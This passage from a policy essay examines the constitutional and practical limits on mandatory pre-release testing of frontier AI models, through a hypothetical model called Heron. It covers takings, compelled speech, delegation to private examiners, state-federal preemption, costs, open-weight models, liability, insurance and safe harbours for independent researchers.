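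The comparison is weaker where the company gets nothing in return. Monsanto received permission to sell, whereas Illinois orders developers to hire an auditor. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a programme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop, explaining that raisins, unlike dangerous pesticides, are "a healthy snack". Heron is more like the pesticide, which helps the government's case, but a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would fit the precedent better than the Illinois audit.

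Public disclosure carries the most legal risk. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) finds only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The case concerned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was unconstitutional. The state had offered no way to claim compensation, so Musser recommends that AI laws provide one, such as arbitration.

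Elon Musk's company xAI has already tried this argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, because xAI had not identified its supposed secrets precisely enough (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

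### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own business. They apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when a law makes a company take a position on a contested subject.

On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel applied this distinction to two California climate laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that requiring them to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk assessments required predictions about uncertain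 future conditions and value judgements about business strategy. The panel decided only whether the challengers were likely to win, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) predicts further review.

"Heron scored 48 on this test on 3 May" looks like a company's report of its own emissions, while "We consider the risk that Heron will contribute to a mass killing acceptable" looks more like a climate risk assessment. The frontier laws in California and Illinois require companies to publish summaries of such judgements, and that requirement now seems more vulnerable. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California but not those in Illinois. A state could also reply that preventing mass deaths is less politically contested than climate policy. The law firm Akerman made a similar point about the Illinois act before this ruling, noting that nobody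 appeared to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risks.

An outside test is easier to defend than a published risk assessment, because a company that lets examiners run its model doesn't have to say anything. Lawmakers could also have the examiner publish the conclusions, as the New York verifier bills would, so that the company doesn't have to state an opinion it rejects.

The Supreme Court may soon change the rules on compelled speech and trade secrets. Drug companies have asked it to overturn a Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. They argue that they should not lose their trade secrets because they work in a regulated industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). xAI supports them in its *Amicus Brief* (2026), arguing that compelled speech typically triggers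 strict scrutiny. In June the court asked the federal government for its view. Morgan (2026) takes this as a sign that the justices are considering the case in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*.

Requiring approval before release raises a different speech problem, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish certain encryption code, but the full court withdrew the decision for rehearing and never replaced it. A developer that wanted to publish Heron's weights could make a similar argument. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model can do, regardless of any ideas the weights might express.

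### Public power in private hands

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set binding wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided. In 2025 it upheld a federal telephone subsidy that a private company helps to run, because the company answers to a government agency.

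The Illinois audit and the July FRONTIER Act are on the safe side of this line. An Illinois auditor reports, and only the attorney general can sue. Under FRONTIER, the licensed examiner can warn the Secretary of Commerce about Heron, but only the Secretary can stop it. A law would be much easier to challenge if it let a private examiner's refusal automatically keep a model off the market, especially if the examiner also worked for the company's competitors. Giving an official the final decision would largely solve the problem, as long as the official could understand the report well enough to disagree with it.

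### States and Washington

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. A developer in San Francisco might still argue that Illinois has no authority over how it tests its models. But the Illinois act, like California's ban, doesn't favour local companies, and Akerman thinks it would probably survive such a challenge. Akerman also thinks a challenge to vague terms such as "expert-level assistance" would be difficult, because courts tolerate some vagueness in civil laws.

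Congress could override state AI laws but so far has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the "patchwork" of state rules and directed federal agencies to work towards overriding them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration has instead pressured states through a Justice Department task force that looks for lawsuits to join, and officials have suggested withholding broadband funding.

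Such pressure can work without a court ruling. After xAI sued and the federal government joined the case, Colorado repealed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. But Akerman points out that the law was already in political trouble and might have been repealed anyway. The Illinois act has much firmer support. It passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5.

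Proposals in Congress have shifted toward preserving state laws. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act was meant to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to an accompanying document. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal version, Roll Call reported. As of early December, all three leading House and Senate proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Even Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state House, said "The states shouldn't be doing this" and would prefer a federal law.

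### Costs, newcomers and incumbents

Delay is probably the biggest drawback of testing before release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that developers earn back a significant share of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If a company releases a new model every two months, a two-week wait takes up almost a quarter of the time between releases. Examiners can reduce the delay by starting while the company is still running its own tests. A deadline for officials would also help, but a law that let the company release the model whenever officials missed the deadline would have the same weakness as American drug regulation before 1962.

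Cost is a smaller concern, at least for the companies that current laws cover. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would burden a start-up more, but one that can spend $100 million on computing for one model could afford another 5% for an audit, and Illinois exempts companies with little revenue.

Trade groups also objected that Illinois was requiring audits before anyone had written standards for them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned of "process for process's sake" and wanted the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut chose to do. That is a fair criticism of an audit in 2026, but the requirement starts in 2028, and auditors have more reason to write standards when they know they will have customers.

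The Illinois act is poorly suited to keeping small companies out of the market, because it exempts them. Some people suspect that it protects OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, since both supported it, but incumbents were divided. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed it. A more realistic danger is that auditors will treat the practices of two or three large developers as the standard. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer method could then fail its audit.

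### Models that are hard to reach

A law can require testing before a developer publishes a model's weights, but it can do little to control the copies afterwards. Someone who downloads the model and trains away its safeguards will almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold for an audit. Examiners should therefore test a downloadable model with the most harmful modifications a user might make, and object before publication if that version is too dangerous.

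The United States can require foreign developers that want American customers to accept its rules, just as it required Monsanto to accept them to sell pesticides there. But a fine has little effect on a company that has no American assets and posts its weights online. If such a company has already released a model as dangerous as Heron, testing Heron will do little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. If Heron is six months ahead of that company's models, however, a test could give hospitals and vaccine makers that long to prepare.

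Models that a company uses only internally are harder for a different reason. *Monsanto* rested on an exchange, and a company that never sells Heron isn't asking for permission to do so. The government would have to rely on its ordinary power to regulate dangerous activities on private property, as it does with explosives and pathogens. That power seems a strong enough basis for confidential testing, but a weaker one for making the company publish its secrets.

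Officials also have to know that the model exists. They could ask the companies that rent out computing power to report very large training runs, though this would miss a developer with its own data centre. Lu (2025) warns in *Compute Monitoring* that this kind of monitoring raises significant constitutional concerns when it requires access to encrypted user data. Reporting only the customer's name and the amount of computation would be much less intrusive. Protected whistleblowers may be the best source of information that these reports don't cover.

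### Alternatives that need less compulsion

Making developers liable for the harm they cause would let each company choose its own precautions and would avoid most arguments about compelled disclosure. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms that a victim can trace to a particular model, and it works badly for catastrophes because the damages could exceed what the company has.

Suppose the company behind Heron is worth $50 billion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average. But the company could lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $500 million on average, which gives it a financial reason to skip the safeguard. Lawsuits also come after the deaths that testing is meant to prevent. Liability can replace some detailed rules about how to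 make a model safe, but not a test of whether Heron helps people make biological weapons.

Requiring developers to carry insurance would ensure that victims receive at least some money. It would also give insurers a reason to ask for audits, and a careful company might pay a lower premium. But insurance can't fully cover a catastrophe. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover about $16 billion, and federal law limits their liability to roughly that amount. The reactors still need licences and inspectors. For AI, insurers might replace some routine checks on ordinary business risks, but they have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what they would have to pay.

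**Purchasing conditions.** A government could refuse to buy Heron until approved examiners had tested it. It could also require access to the test results in the contract, which the company would be free to decline. Banks and hospitals could make similar demands. These conditions could improve testing quickly, without waiting for Congress, but they would give no leverage over a developer that doesn't need those customers. A government that used its contracts to control unrelated products or speech could also run into the constitutional limits it was trying to avoid.

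**Protection for uninvited researchers.** In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal that developers make two promises to people who test public models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing them, for instance under anti-hacking law. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps through an impartial review of applications for access. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly. These commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could turn them into law.

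This would bring in far more people than any official examiner could hire, including speakers of languages that the developer never tested. It could replace some compulsory testing for ordinary flaws in released models. But uninvited researchers would see Heron only once it was public and with its safeguards on, so they couldn't replace an examination before release.
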